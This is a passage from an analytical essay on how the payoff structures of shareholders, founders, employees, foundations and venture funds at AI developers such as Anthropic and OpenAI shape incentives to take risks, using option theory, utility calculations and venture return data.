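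If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise in the share price would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion. Below that value, the Foundation holds a quarter of the company, so its payoff rises in proportion to the company's value. Above it, outsiders can't calculate the Foundation's payoff because OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant would bring. The Foundation's claim is less convex than it was under the caps, while the early investors' returns are no longer capped.

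OpenAI is still private. It has postponed its listing to next year, citing growing doubts about the safety of AI models as one reason, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026). Its newest investors may therefore still have preferences or other protections that Anthropic's investors gave up.

### Anthropic's shares after the listing

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held most of it, Mint reported. In its November listing, Anthropic sold $91.6 billion of shares to the public, including those the banks bought with their option, and existing holders sold about $2 billion more (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares from Anthropic at the same price of $83 each. Before fees, Anthropic received about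 $117.6 billion from its sales to the public and to these companies, nearly as much as the $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of common stock. Only Class A and Class N give their holders a claim on the company's money, and the claim is the same for both. Class N, held mostly by business partners, carries no votes. The other three classes, held by the trust, the founders and other employees, exist for control and pay their holders nothing.

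Each of the seven founders had between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some stock options, at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. The founders planned to sell only a small part of their shares at the listing.

A wholly owned subsidiary, the Public Benefit Fund, has a more convex claim. It received about 847 million shares, a little under 5% of the company. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises by another 50%, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If that means 2% of the whole company, a fund with 5% of a company worth 100 could have 7%, or 10.5, when the company is worth 150, and 9%, or about 20, when it is worth 225. A constant 5% would be worth 7.5 and then 11.25. The added shares dilute the other shareholders,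 so their payoff rises slightly less steeply as the price climbs. But the board decides whether to add the shares, and the money would go to public purposes rather than to anyone who runs the company.

Employees' options have to be checked individually because the shape of the payoff depends on the strike price. An option lets an employee buy shares at its strike price, which is the share price on the day he received it. When shares are worth $83, an employee with a $2 strike gains or loses almost a dollar for every dollar the price moves, so his payoff is close to a straight line. A new employee with an $83 strike gets nothing unless the price rises, so his payoff bends at the current price. Many large private companies give employees shares instead of options, which removes that bend.

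### Compute commitments as fixed claims

Anthropic has few ordinary debts for its size. The largest fixed claims on it are $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A Barron's article republished by Mint puts the total at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030, and mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without fixed amounts. These commitments resemble debt because most of the bills will still come due if customers buy less than Anthropic expects.

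Anthropic had a commercial reason to sign these long contracts. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term contracts, at far higher prices than comparable capacity under multiyear contracts. This contributed to an operating loss of $567 million. A long contract makes each unit of computing cheaper but harder to give up. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion.

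Press reports disagree about the total and about how much Anthropic can cancel. Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September and reported $518 billion over a decade, of which about 80% was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The contracts in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries the Reuters report, account for that percentage almost exactly:

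| Contract in the September draft | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $111.1 billion | Must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Must pay any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach |
| Leases of Broadcom equipment | $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
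| AMD | More than $20 billion expected | Terms not reported |

The first four total $413.7 billion, or 80% of the $518 billion. Most of the remaining 20% is the contract with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) also contrasts the cloud companies' firm contracts with Musk's deal, which has an exit.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft had grown to $276.2 billion by early November. The xAI contract had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, but Mint reported that either side could still cancel it with 90 days' notice. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that another widely quoted total, $807 billion, mixes firm commitments with possible spending. The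 reports therefore differ mainly because they describe different contracts at different dates.

The three cloud contracts and the Broadcom leases, at their September value, total about $437 billion. Reporters have described that amount as firm, so it can serve as a lower bound, with the full $895.4 billion as the upper bound. If the full total includes the xAI contract, it is too high, because only about 90 days of that contract's fees are fixed, or roughly $9 billion at $3.1 billion a month. Subtracting the rest of those fees leaves about $784 billion, which is probably the best estimate of what Anthropic cannot cancel, though it assumes that the smaller contracts are as firm as the large ones.

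Even a firm commitment to buy capacity is a weaker claim than a bond. Anthropic pays for capacity as suppliers deliver it, so it gets something useful for its money and owes nothing for a data centre that nobody builds. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers could recover part of their loss by selling the capacity to someone else.

How much lenders could recover is doubtful. In October several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for lease to Anthropic. According to UA.News, Broadcom promised to cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount if Anthropic stopped paying. This could cost Broadcom about $43 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA said Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

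### How near Anthropic is to its commitments

The distance measure from the discussion of indebted companies can show whether these claims matter to Anthropic's shareholders today. A first estimate treats the whole $895.4 billion as debt, which overstates the problem, and assumes Anthropic pays half of it evenly from 2027 to 2030 and the rest evenly from 2031 to 2045. At an interest rate of 9%, the payments are worth about $530 billion today and fall due after about five years on average, weighted by their value. Asianet Newsable put the company's valuation at about $1.4 trillion at a share price of $78, which implies about $1.5 trillion at $83. The shares and commitments together are worth about $2.0 trillion.

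The natural logarithm of 2.0/0.53 is about 1.3. At 60% volatility over five years, σ√T is also about 1.3, so the score is about 1. For the commitments due within a year, the score is above 5. Anthropic's shareholders therefore gain almost nothing from extra risk that would play out within a year, but they gain something from extra risk that would play out over five years.

Under the Black–Scholes formula, Anthropic's shares would gain about 7% if its volatility rose from 20% to 60% and the value of the whole company stayed the same. A gamble that raised volatility this much would still leave shareholders worse off if it cost the company more than about 5% of its value. If suppliers could recover half of what Anthropic had promised them, the 7% gain would fall to about 2%. These figures are rough because the payment dates are assumed and there is almost no share price history from which to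 estimate volatility. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's limited liability towards its suppliers now gives shareholders a weak reason to gamble.

Some of those suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares were worth about $159 billion at the offer price, more than the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it through April 2036. Amazon also has to pay its own costs out of that $110 billion. A gamble that moved value from Anthropic's suppliers to its shareholders would hurt Amazon as a supplier but help it as a shareholder, so Amazon has less reason than an ordinary lender to demand protection against one. It also has little formal power over Anthropic. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon's shares carry no votes and that it has no seat on the board.

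### Other developers' debts

OpenAI's fixed claims are harder to add up. Mint reported that OpenAI had raised its projected spending on computing power to around $750 billion through 2030, but that is not a commitment. Some of the contracts behind the projection have been announced. In October 2025 Microsoft said OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, and in November Amazon announced a $38 billion agreement. The companies did not publish the terms on which OpenAI could cancel. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI's partners, including SoftBank and Oracle, were on course to borrow nearly $100 billion for projects tied to it. Those debts appear in other companies' accounts, although the lenders depend on OpenAI's payments. Counting only OpenAI's own loans would therefore miss most of the claims that resemble debt.

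xAI borrowed more openly. It raised $5 billion of debt in mid-2025, having already taken over the social network X, which owed about $12 billion. At that point a young AI company with heavy costs had substantial ordinary debt, and its shareholders had the kind of convex payoff that theory describes. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it, and SpaceX later raised $75 billion by listing its own shares. As in the merger example above, the surplus from one business can now help pay the debts of another, to the extent that SpaceX stands behind xAI's loans. That protects lenders and reduces the shareholders' gain from gambling with the AI business alone.

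Musk's pay may be more convex than his shares. Reuters reported in April 2026 that SpaceX's board had promised him a large block of shares if the company reached a market value of $7.5 trillion and established a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. Such an award pays nothing for a moderate success, so it favours long shots. But it is a poor guide to his incentives in AI, because no AI model could meet the Mars condition alone. His existing shares are also a large claim, and they rise and fall with the company's value.

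Google and Meta fund most of their AI work with money from their other businesses. In 2025 Google's parent Alphabet generated about $165 billion in operating cash and Meta about $116 billion, mainly from advertising. Both also borrow, and Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. But each company was worth more than $1 trillion, so its shareholders rather than its lenders would bear the loss from almost any failed AI project. Shareholders may still approve of an expensive gamble because they expect it to be profitable on average.

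### Where the payoffs are convex today

The next table rates only how much each holder gains from spread around the same mean.

| Holder | Where the payoff bends | Convexity now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common holders of a young developer | At the sum of the investors' preferences | Strong if the company is worth little more than that sum |
| Investors in a private developer's latest round | At the valuation where they would convert | Strong near it, gone after a listing |
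| Employees with new options | At the current share price | Strong |
| Anthropic's Class A and N shareholders | At the compute commitments | Weak |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | At each 50% rise in the share price | Moderate, if the board adds the shares |
| OpenAI's early investors | At the old cap until 2025 | Concave at the cap before, close to linear now |
| OpenAI Foundation | At ten times the 2025 share price | Weak, unless the warrant is very large |
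| Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders | At debts far below the company's value | Almost none |

Convexity is strongest in young companies and newly granted options, and weakest in the companies with the most money to spend on AI. Most shareholders of the well-known developers now have nearly linear payoffs. The ratings for individual employees and OpenAI's newest investors are less certain because they depend on contracts that few outsiders have seen.

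A fall in Anthropic's share price could change its rating quickly, because its commitments would stay the same. If the shares lost four fifths of their value, they would be worth about $300 billion, against commitments worth about $530 billion today, and the five-year score would drop from about 1 to about 0.3. The same rise in volatility, from 20% to 60%, would then increase the value of the shares by more than half. Shareholders would have the strongest reason to gamble just after the AI business had disappointed them, when money for safety work might also be hardest to find. A board could prepare by recalculating the score whenever the company signs a large contract or its share price falls sharply.

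## Ask whether the people who decide want the gamble

A person may refuse a gamble even if it raises the average value of his stake. If a founder has nearly everything he owns in one company, losing it could hurt him more than doubling it would please him. A convex claim makes the gamble more attractive, but whether that outweighs his risk aversion depends largely on what else he owns.

### A founder with one large stake

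Suppose a founder receives whatever a company is worth above 40. A safe plan makes the company worth 50 for certain, and a risky plan makes it worth 35 or 65 with equal odds. His stake is worth 10 under the safe plan and either 0 or 25 under the risky one, for an average of 12.5. The company's average value is 50 under both plans, so the extra 2.5 comes entirely from the convexity of his claim.

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which assigns a number to each level of wealth. A common choice is the natural logarithm, under which every doubling of wealth is equally welcome, whether from 10 to 20 or from 20 to 40. If w is the founder's other wealth, he accepts the gamble when

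½ ln(w + 25) + ½ ln(w) > ln(w + 10)

Doubling both sides and removing the logarithms gives

w(w + 25) > (w + 10)²

w² + 25w > w² + 20w + 100

The squares cancel, leaving 5w > 100, so he accepts the gamble only if his other wealth is above 20. The next table shows the gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed stake he would value equally.

| Other wealth | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | His choice |
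| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.1 | Refuse |
| 5 | 7.2 | Refuse |
| 20 | 10.0 | Indifferent |
| 100 | 11.8 | Accept |

If a stake is worth s for certain without the gamble, and either g or nothing with equal odds with it, the threshold for the founder's other wealth is s²/(g − 2s), provided g is more than twice s. Doubling both s and g doubles the threshold. A founder with other wealth of 25 would accept the original gamble, but he would refuse if the company gave him twice as much of the same convex claim, because the threshold would rise to 40.

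### Why options can make their holders cautious

The economist Stephen Ross worked out the general case in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004). Let f(x) be a manager's wealth when the company is worth x, and let A be his risk aversion, defined as −u″/u′, where u′ is the slope of his utility function and u″ is the rate at which that slope changes. (For logarithmic utility, A is 1 divided by his wealth.) Applying the chain rule to u(f(x)) shows that he treats small gambles on the company's value as if his risk aversion were

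A(f(x)) × f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x)

The last term is the convexity effect. If his pay bends upwards, f″ is positive and he becomes bolder. A steeper slope f′ makes him more cautious, because pay that moves more with the company's value exposes him to more risk. Ross called this the magnification effect. The option also changes the manager's wealth, and his risk aversion may change with it. An option on top of his salary makes him richer and usually bolder, while one that replaces salary may leave him poorer and more cautious if the company does badly.

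Ross concluded that no pay schedule makes everyone more willing to take risks, whatever their utility function, and he dismissed as folklore the common belief that options always increase risk-taking. When the asset's value is far above an option's strike price, a small gamble doesn't reach the bend in the payoff, so the convexity effect disappears, but the option still magnifies the gamble.

*Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) studies a risk-averse manager who holds a call option on the assets he controls and can change their volatility over time. As the assets approach zero, he raises volatility without limit, because his option is almost worthless and he has little left to lose. He avoids letting the assets finish near the strike price, where the option would pay hardly anything, so they end up either far above or far below it. But he sometimes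 takes less risk than he would with his own money, and giving him more options makes him reduce volatility further. The manager in this study can adjust risk smoothly, whereas a developer's leaders often face a few large choices, such as whether to release an AI model.

Rules about when managers may use their options can also affect how much risk they take. Brisley (2004), in *Executive Stock Options*, points out that a fixed number of options usually vests (becomes usable) over several years, regardless of the share price. If the share price rises far above the strike price in the meantime, a manager can hold valuable options he cannot yet cash in, which may make him more cautious about new projects.

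### How much founders' stakes are worth to them

Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, applied this kind of reasoning to about 20 years of data on venture-backed founders. Founders received an average of $5.8 million in cash when their companies went public or were acquired, but almost three quarters received nothing, and a few received more than a billion dollars. Hall and Woodward compared these rewards and the founders' low salaries with what the founders could have earned in a safe salaried job. For someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two, the gamble of starting a company was worth only slightly more than zero.

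The founder above has logarithmic utility, which has a coefficient of one, so Hall and Woodward assumed a more cautious person. With a coefficient of two, the founder would need other wealth of 50 rather than 20 to accept.

People still start companies. Perhaps founders mind risk less than most people, enjoy the work, or expect to beat the odds. With other wealth of 5 and logarithmic utility, the founder in the example would accept the gamble if he were optimistic enough to put the chance of success at just over 61% instead of 50%. He would then appear to like risk even though he disliked it.

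### What executives did when their options changed

Boards may give more options to executives whose companies are already about to take risks, so a simple comparison of pay and volatility is weak evidence that options cause risk-taking. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoid this problem by using pay plans that cover several years. Option grants often rise sharply when a new plan begins, and that date usually depends on the calendar rather than on anything the company has just learned. At the average level of grants in the sample, 10% more new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. A volatility of 40%, for example, would rise to between 41.1% and 41.7%.

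That effect is real, and larger increases in options could have a much larger effect. However, NBER's *Option Grants and CEO Risk-Taking* (2017) attributes most of it to borrowing. An executive can make the shares riskier by replacing equity with debt, without changing the products. Chicago Booth's *Should You Give Your CEO Stock Options?*, an article on an earlier draft of the paper, describes the extra risk as moderate and possibly useful to shareholders whose executives are too timid.

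*Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (2012), by Rachel Hayes, Michael Lemmon and Mingming Qiu, found less evidence that options encourage risk-taking. From 2005, an American accounting rule required companies to report the value of the options they granted as an expense. This made options look more costly without changing the incentives they gave. Companies cut their use of options sharply, but Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that the companies then invested or financed themselves more cautiously.

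*The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk* uses the same rule to study a narrower decision, how much oil and gas producers hedged between 2003 and 2007. The companies that cut option pay because of the rule did hedge considerably more. Hedging is quick to change and easy to measure, so an effect may show up there and not in a company's broad investment figures. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, which later reviewed this literature, calls the evidence mixed.

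Todd Gormley, David Matsa and Todd Milbourn came closer to the problem of tail risk in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (2013). They studied companies that learned they had exposed workers to a carcinogen. Such a company faces a small chance of ruinous lawsuits, much as a developer might after finding a dangerous capability in a model it has already sold. Boards responded by reducing managers' exposure to the share price. Managers whose pay was less convex did more to protect the company by cutting debt and research spending, building up cash and buying businesses in other industries.

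None of those steps makes a chemical less dangerous to a worker. Gormley and colleagues' evidence suggests that convex pay weakens precautions against losses the company will bear, but it doesn't show how pay affects how carefully managers protect other people.

Options with a strike near the current price can be especially bad at discouraging rare disasters. Suppose a safe plan makes a company worth 100. A shortcut has a 95% chance of making it worth 102 and a 5% chance of making it worth nothing, for an average of 96.9.

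| Claim | Safe plan | Average with the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole company | 100 | 96.9 |
| Option with a strike of 2 | 98 | 95 |
| Option with a strike of 90 | 10 | 11.4 |
| The same option, capped at 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Only the uncapped option with a strike of 90 rewards the shortcut. It turns a 2% rise in the company's value into a 20% rise in pay, and its holder can lose only 10 in the disaster. Capping the option removes the reward. *Risk Choices and Compensation Design* analyses such capped options, called collars, as a way to deter tail risk among managers who are guaranteed some minimum pay. But even a well-designed collar works only if the disaster lowers the company's value. If the shortcut harmed strangers and left the company worth 102, all the uncapped claims in the table would reward it, and the collar would pay the same with or without it.

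### What Anthropic's founders and staff could lose

Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, Financial Express reported. Those shares were worth about $280 million before tax at the offer price and made up 1.4% of a typical founder's holding. Options make up less than 1% of each holding, so the founders' personal payoff is about as linear as any other shareholder's, though it is extremely concentrated in one company.

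If $280 million were a founder's only other wealth and his utility were logarithmic, the threshold formula implies that he would refuse an even chance of losing his $20 billion stake unless success would multiply it by more than 70. Anthropic's compute commitments are too weak a source of convexity to overcome caution of that kind. By the earlier estimate, its shares would gain about 7% in value if the company's volatility rose from 20% to 60%. Suppose the founder owned almost nothing else and could not sell for five years. If the volatility of his shares rose by the same amount, with normally distributed logarithmic returns, his certainty equivalent would be multiplied by

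e^(−½ × (0.6² − 0.2²) × 5) = e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45

Even after the 7% gain, the change would be as unwelcome to him as losing about half his stake.

Logarithmic utility may poorly describe someone with $280 million in cash, who can already buy nearly anything he wants for himself. But if he hardly cares about further billions, a convex payoff gives him little reason to gamble. His beliefs about AI, his standing and his wish to win would then matter more than his shares.

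Employees have less to fall back on than founders. The Paypers (2026) predicted that the listing would create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former staff. An employee with $3 million in shares and modest savings may be more anxious to protect the share price than a founder with thousands of times as much. New recruits whose options have a strike price near the current share price have less to lose, since a failed gamble would cost them only potential gains.

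Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, holds 9.5 million shares, about 98% of them as options. He joined in April 2024, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value, so the strike prices on his early grants are probably far below $83. If so, his options now behave almost like shares, and the magnification effect gives him a strong reason for caution. Financial Express reported that he sold no shares in the listing.

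Selling shares can make a founder more willing to gamble. Suppose the founder in the first example has other wealth of 6 and sells half his stake for 5. His other wealth rises to 11 and, because his stake has halved, the threshold falls from 20 to 10, so he now accepts a gamble he would have refused before the sale. OpenAI's current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, which probably made at least some of them less worried about a fall in the company's value. Such sales also give staff the means to leave if they object to the risks.

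### Altman and the executive without shares

Equity less easily explains risk-taking by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, and the recapitalisation of October 2025 gave him none. If he still has none, neither the warrant nor the end of the profit caps directly affects his personal wealth. But he has had outside investments that could gain from OpenAI's growth, including shares in Reddit, which licenses its data to OpenAI.

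An executive who owns no shares may still favor a gamble. He gains no money if it succeeds and loses none if it fails, so other rewards, such as fame, influence and keeping his job, weigh more heavily. Judging Altman's incentives requires knowing about those rewards and about any shares or options the board may grant him before OpenAI lists. An option struck at the listing price would give him a convex claim he does not now have.

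### Whether giving the money away makes its owner bolder

Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledges at the latest private share price. At the offer price of $83, they would be worth more than $110 billion. The prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not set the timing or the recipients.

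If a founder cared only about the fifth he keeps, the pledge would make him more willing to gamble. In the logarithmic example, he would face a choice between a certain 2 and an equal chance of 5 or nothing, and the threshold would fall from 20 to 4.

The founder presumably also cares about the causes he gives to, so it matters how large his gift is relative to their budgets. A donor who adds a little to a large budget can expect each dollar to do about as much good as the last, so he has reason to maximise the average gift. Suppose the founder gives his whole stake to one cause, and the good that cause does rises with the logarithm of its budget. If the cause already has 1,000 from other donors, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 12.4, almost the average of 12.5. If it has only 5 from others, the certainty equivalent is 7.2, and he would refuse the gamble, as he did when the money was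 his own.

Global health or poverty relief could absorb a founder's gift in roughly the first way, but AI safety research could not, because the pledges come to far more than the field now spends. The founders' gifts would also rise and fall in value together, along with the Public Benefit Fund's shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. A cause that relied on all of them would depend on one company for most of its budget, and a donor who took this into account would be more cautious than one who considered only his own gift.

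The right to revoke a pledge could make a founder's private payoff convex. Suppose he has a stake worth 10 and plans to keep 2 and give away the rest. If the stake fell to 2, he could cancel the gift and still keep 2, so the charities would bear the whole loss. There is no sign that any founder intends this, but a binding pledge would rule it out.

A donor who no longer minds uncertainty about how much he will be able to give may still care about tail risk. If he gives because he cares about other people, harm to them is a reason to reject the gamble, whatever happens to his shares. Giving money away therefore weakens the financial reason for commercial caution without creating a reason to endanger the public.

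### Votes without a share of the profits

Anthropic's founders hold about 10% of the company but control most of its votes. Their special share, held through a company called the Founder LLC, carries 50.1% of the total vote. Each of the LLC's seven members has one vote on how to cast it, so any four can decide, as Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live*. With their own shares added, the founders have about 61% of the vote on general matters. Their control through the LLC doesn't depend on the size of their economic stake, and new share issues cannot dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Sataua notes that a founder could give away up to 98% of the Class A shares they had at the listing and still keep their vote in the LLC.

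A founder who did so would have almost no money at stake in a decision that could make or lose billions for everyone else. That would remove nearly all of his financial reason to gamble, but also the fear of loss that, on the figures above, now gives him good reason not to.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, already has that separation, because Anthropic designed it for five financially disinterested trustees. The directors are less detached. Reed Hastings and Christopher Liddell each hold 9,410 share units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and Vas Narasimhan holds shares and units worth nearly $15 million. The value of these holdings changes linearly with the share price. Another director, Yasmin Razavi, owns no shares in her own name, but she is a partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own shares. If she receives part of those funds' profits, as venture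 partners usually do, her claim may be more convex than the others'.

It is uncertain how much the trust could restrain the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks its trustees look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remained in the LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition would begin, after which Anthropic would redeem the founders' and employees' voting shares for nothing. The trust would then face much less opposition.

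Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares. He can approve an expensive AI project that other shareholders dislike, but he bears about an eighth of any loss himself.

OpenAI's Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it also has a very large financial claim on the company, through its stake of about 26% and the warrant. Nearly all of its wealth is in that one company, so if it valued its charitable budget the way the logarithmic founder values his wealth, it would be wary of gambling, despite the warrant. Its board members do not own the stake, and they would lose far less than the charity if the stake fell in value. Under terms settled with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the company's directors must set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

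## Work out what venture investors reward

A venture fund may want a company to take gambles that its founder would refuse, because the fund owns stakes in many companies and can survive most of them failing if a few do extremely well.

### How lopsided the returns are

In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that more than half of the American venture investments they examined ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times their cost produced about half of the gross returns. *Liquidity events and returns of EIF-backed VC investments* shows a similar pattern in about 3,600 investments made between 1996 and 2015 with support from the European Investment Fund. About 70% of those that had ended lost money, and the 4% that returned at least five times their cost produced about half of the proceeds.

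The same shape appears between funding rounds. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) uses a startup's funding growth as a proxy for its success and counts that growth as zero if the startup raises no new money within three years. A few startups reached multiples of about ten, and most stayed near or below one.

In a power law, the chance that an investment returns at least x times its cost is

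P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^(−(α − 1))

for every x above some minimum m. The exponent α determines how quickly extreme results thin out. If α is 2.3, a return ten times as high is about 20 times as rare. If α is 1.8, it is only about 6 times as rare.

Steady growth is enough to produce this shape, as the venture investor Jerry Neumann shows in *Power Laws in Venture* (2015). Suppose a company's value grows at a continuous rate g until someone buys it, and the wait for a buyer is exponentially distributed with an average of i years. The chance that the wait exceeds t years is e^(−t/i). The investment returns more than x times its cost only if the wait exceeds ln(x)/g, which has a probability of x^(−1/(gi)), so α = 1 + 1/(gi). With growth of 26% a year and an average wait of four years, α is 1.96. Doubling the growth rate would lower α to about 1.5. An investor who wants a fatter tail therefore has to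 find companies that grow faster or hold them longer.

If the exponent α is 2 or less, the average return is infinite. The average of any actual sample is finite, but it tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because eventually a new winner outweighs all the earlier ones combined. The largest of n returns is typically around n^(1/(α − 1)) times the minimum. Among 100 investments, that is about 35 times the minimum if α is 2.3 and about 316 times if α is 1.8. Taken literally, an infinite average would justify buying any startup at any price, which Othman (2020) calls unsettling in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*.

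Othman's own estimate is about 2.3, from 1,808 early investments made through AngelList, a company that sells services to funds. Investors had not yet sold many of these stakes, so he generally valued them at the price of the company's latest funding round. *Power Laws in Venture* lists 16 estimates between 1.68 and 2.27, most of them a little below 2. Neumann calculated several from summary charts and puts their error at 0.1 to 0.2 either way, enough to move many of them to the other side of 2. The returns may not follow a power law at all. *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (Scherer, 1996) found a distribution closer to the log-normal, using data that included two large samples of high-technology startups. A log-normal distribution also has a long tail, but its average is always finite.

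Real returns also have a ceiling. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits a power law with an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the investment, but notes that the industry's largest returns over two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the investment. With those parameters, the average return is 7.35 times the investment with no ceiling, 2.6 times with a ceiling of 1,000 times, and 1.9 times with a ceiling of 50 times. Most of the theoretical average therefore comes from successes larger than any the industry has seen. An investor may still believe that AI will produce one, but would need reasons specific to AI, because past venture returns don't support that belief.

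### Why a fund accepts what a founder refuses

Suppose a founder and a fund each own half of a company through ordinary shares. They can sell it now for 30, or carry on with a 5% chance of it being worth 1,000 and a 95% chance of it being worth nothing. Carrying on is worth 50 on average. A founder with other wealth of 5 and logarithmic utility would value his half of the gamble at about 1.3, so he would rather sell and take 15.

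A fund that owned half of 100 such companies would collect 1,500 by selling them all. It would collect 2,500 on average by carrying on, with an 88% chance of collecting at least 1,500 if the outcomes were independent. The fund's investors, such as pension funds, usually keep most of their money elsewhere, so the remaining risk need not worry them much.

If the chance of success were 2%, the gamble would still be extremely lopsided, but carrying on would be worth only 20 per company on average, and the fund would collect about 1,000 instead of 1,500. Diversification wouldn't help, because it makes the average result more certain without raising it.

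The rarer the winners are, the more widely a fund has to spread its money. Othman drew portfolios of 10 at random from his 1,808 investments and found that about two thirds did worse than a portfolio with an equal stake in every company, mostly because they had missed the few large successes. Spreading money helps less when companies share the same risk. A fund with 100 AI startups could lose most of them at once if demand for AI fell short of expectations.

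### The fund manager's option

Take a fund of 100 whose manager keeps a fifth of any profit, and a choice between a certain 110 and a gamble.

| Value of the fund at the end | Manager | Investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110, for certain | 2 | 108 |
| 500, with a 20% chance | 80 | 420 |
| 5, with an 80% chance | 0 | 5 |
| Average of the gamble (104) | 16 | 88 |

The gamble lowers the fund's average value by 6, because the investors lose 20 on average and the manager gains 14. If he cared only about his average share of the profits, he would accept the gamble whenever the chance of reaching 500 was above 2.5%. At 2.5%, the fund would be worth about 17 on average, so he would be willing to lose more than four fifths of his investors' money on average.

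Few managers would do this, partly because they hope to raise another fund. Suppose the next fund is worth F to the manager and he can raise it only if this one makes a profit. The certain 110 is then worth 2 + F to him and the gamble 16 + 0.2F, so he prefers the certain result if F is above 17.5. Managers typically also charge a yearly fee of about 2% of the money committed to them. Over ten years, the fees on another fund of 100 would come to 20 before expenses, which could be just enough to make him choose the certain result.

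Like any option holder, he also gains less from a gamble once the fund is worth far more than investors paid in.

### The bargain between investors and founders

For about thirty years, most scholars described venture investors as monitors. On this view, a founder knows more about his company than the people funding it, and he may waste their money or use it for his own benefit. Investors protect themselves by paying him in shares, releasing money in stages, taking preferred stock, and sitting on the board, where they may eventually replace him. Some scholars worried that common shares, which rank behind the investors' preferred stock, would tempt founders to gamble, and they expected investors to restrain them.

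In *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023), the law professors Broughman and Wansley argue that investors want more risk than founders do, and that the two sides strike an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues a high-risk strategy that might produce an enormous success. In return, the investors let the founder sell some shares early if the company grows, keep the founder in the job if it struggles, and arrange a soft landing if it fails, such as a face-saving sale or a new position.

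In their worked example, a startup needs $20 million in two rounds. A low-risk strategy makes it worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million with equal odds, for an average of $33 million. A high-risk strategy has a 50% chance of making it worth nothing, a 25% chance of $50 million and a 25% chance of $150 million, for an average of $50 million. The founder has no other wealth, and his utility is the square root of what he receives.

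He prefers the low-risk strategy if the investors hold common stock. He switches to the high-risk one if they hold participating preferred stock, which entitles them to their $20 million back plus a percentage of the rest, because the low-risk strategy would then leave him nothing in two of its four outcomes and very little in a third.

Preferred stock persuades him to gamble but does nothing to make the gamble comfortable. Broughman and Wansley calculate how much he would value three deals, in millions of dollars:

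| Investor | Average payout | Cost of bearing risk | Private benefits | Worth to the founder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
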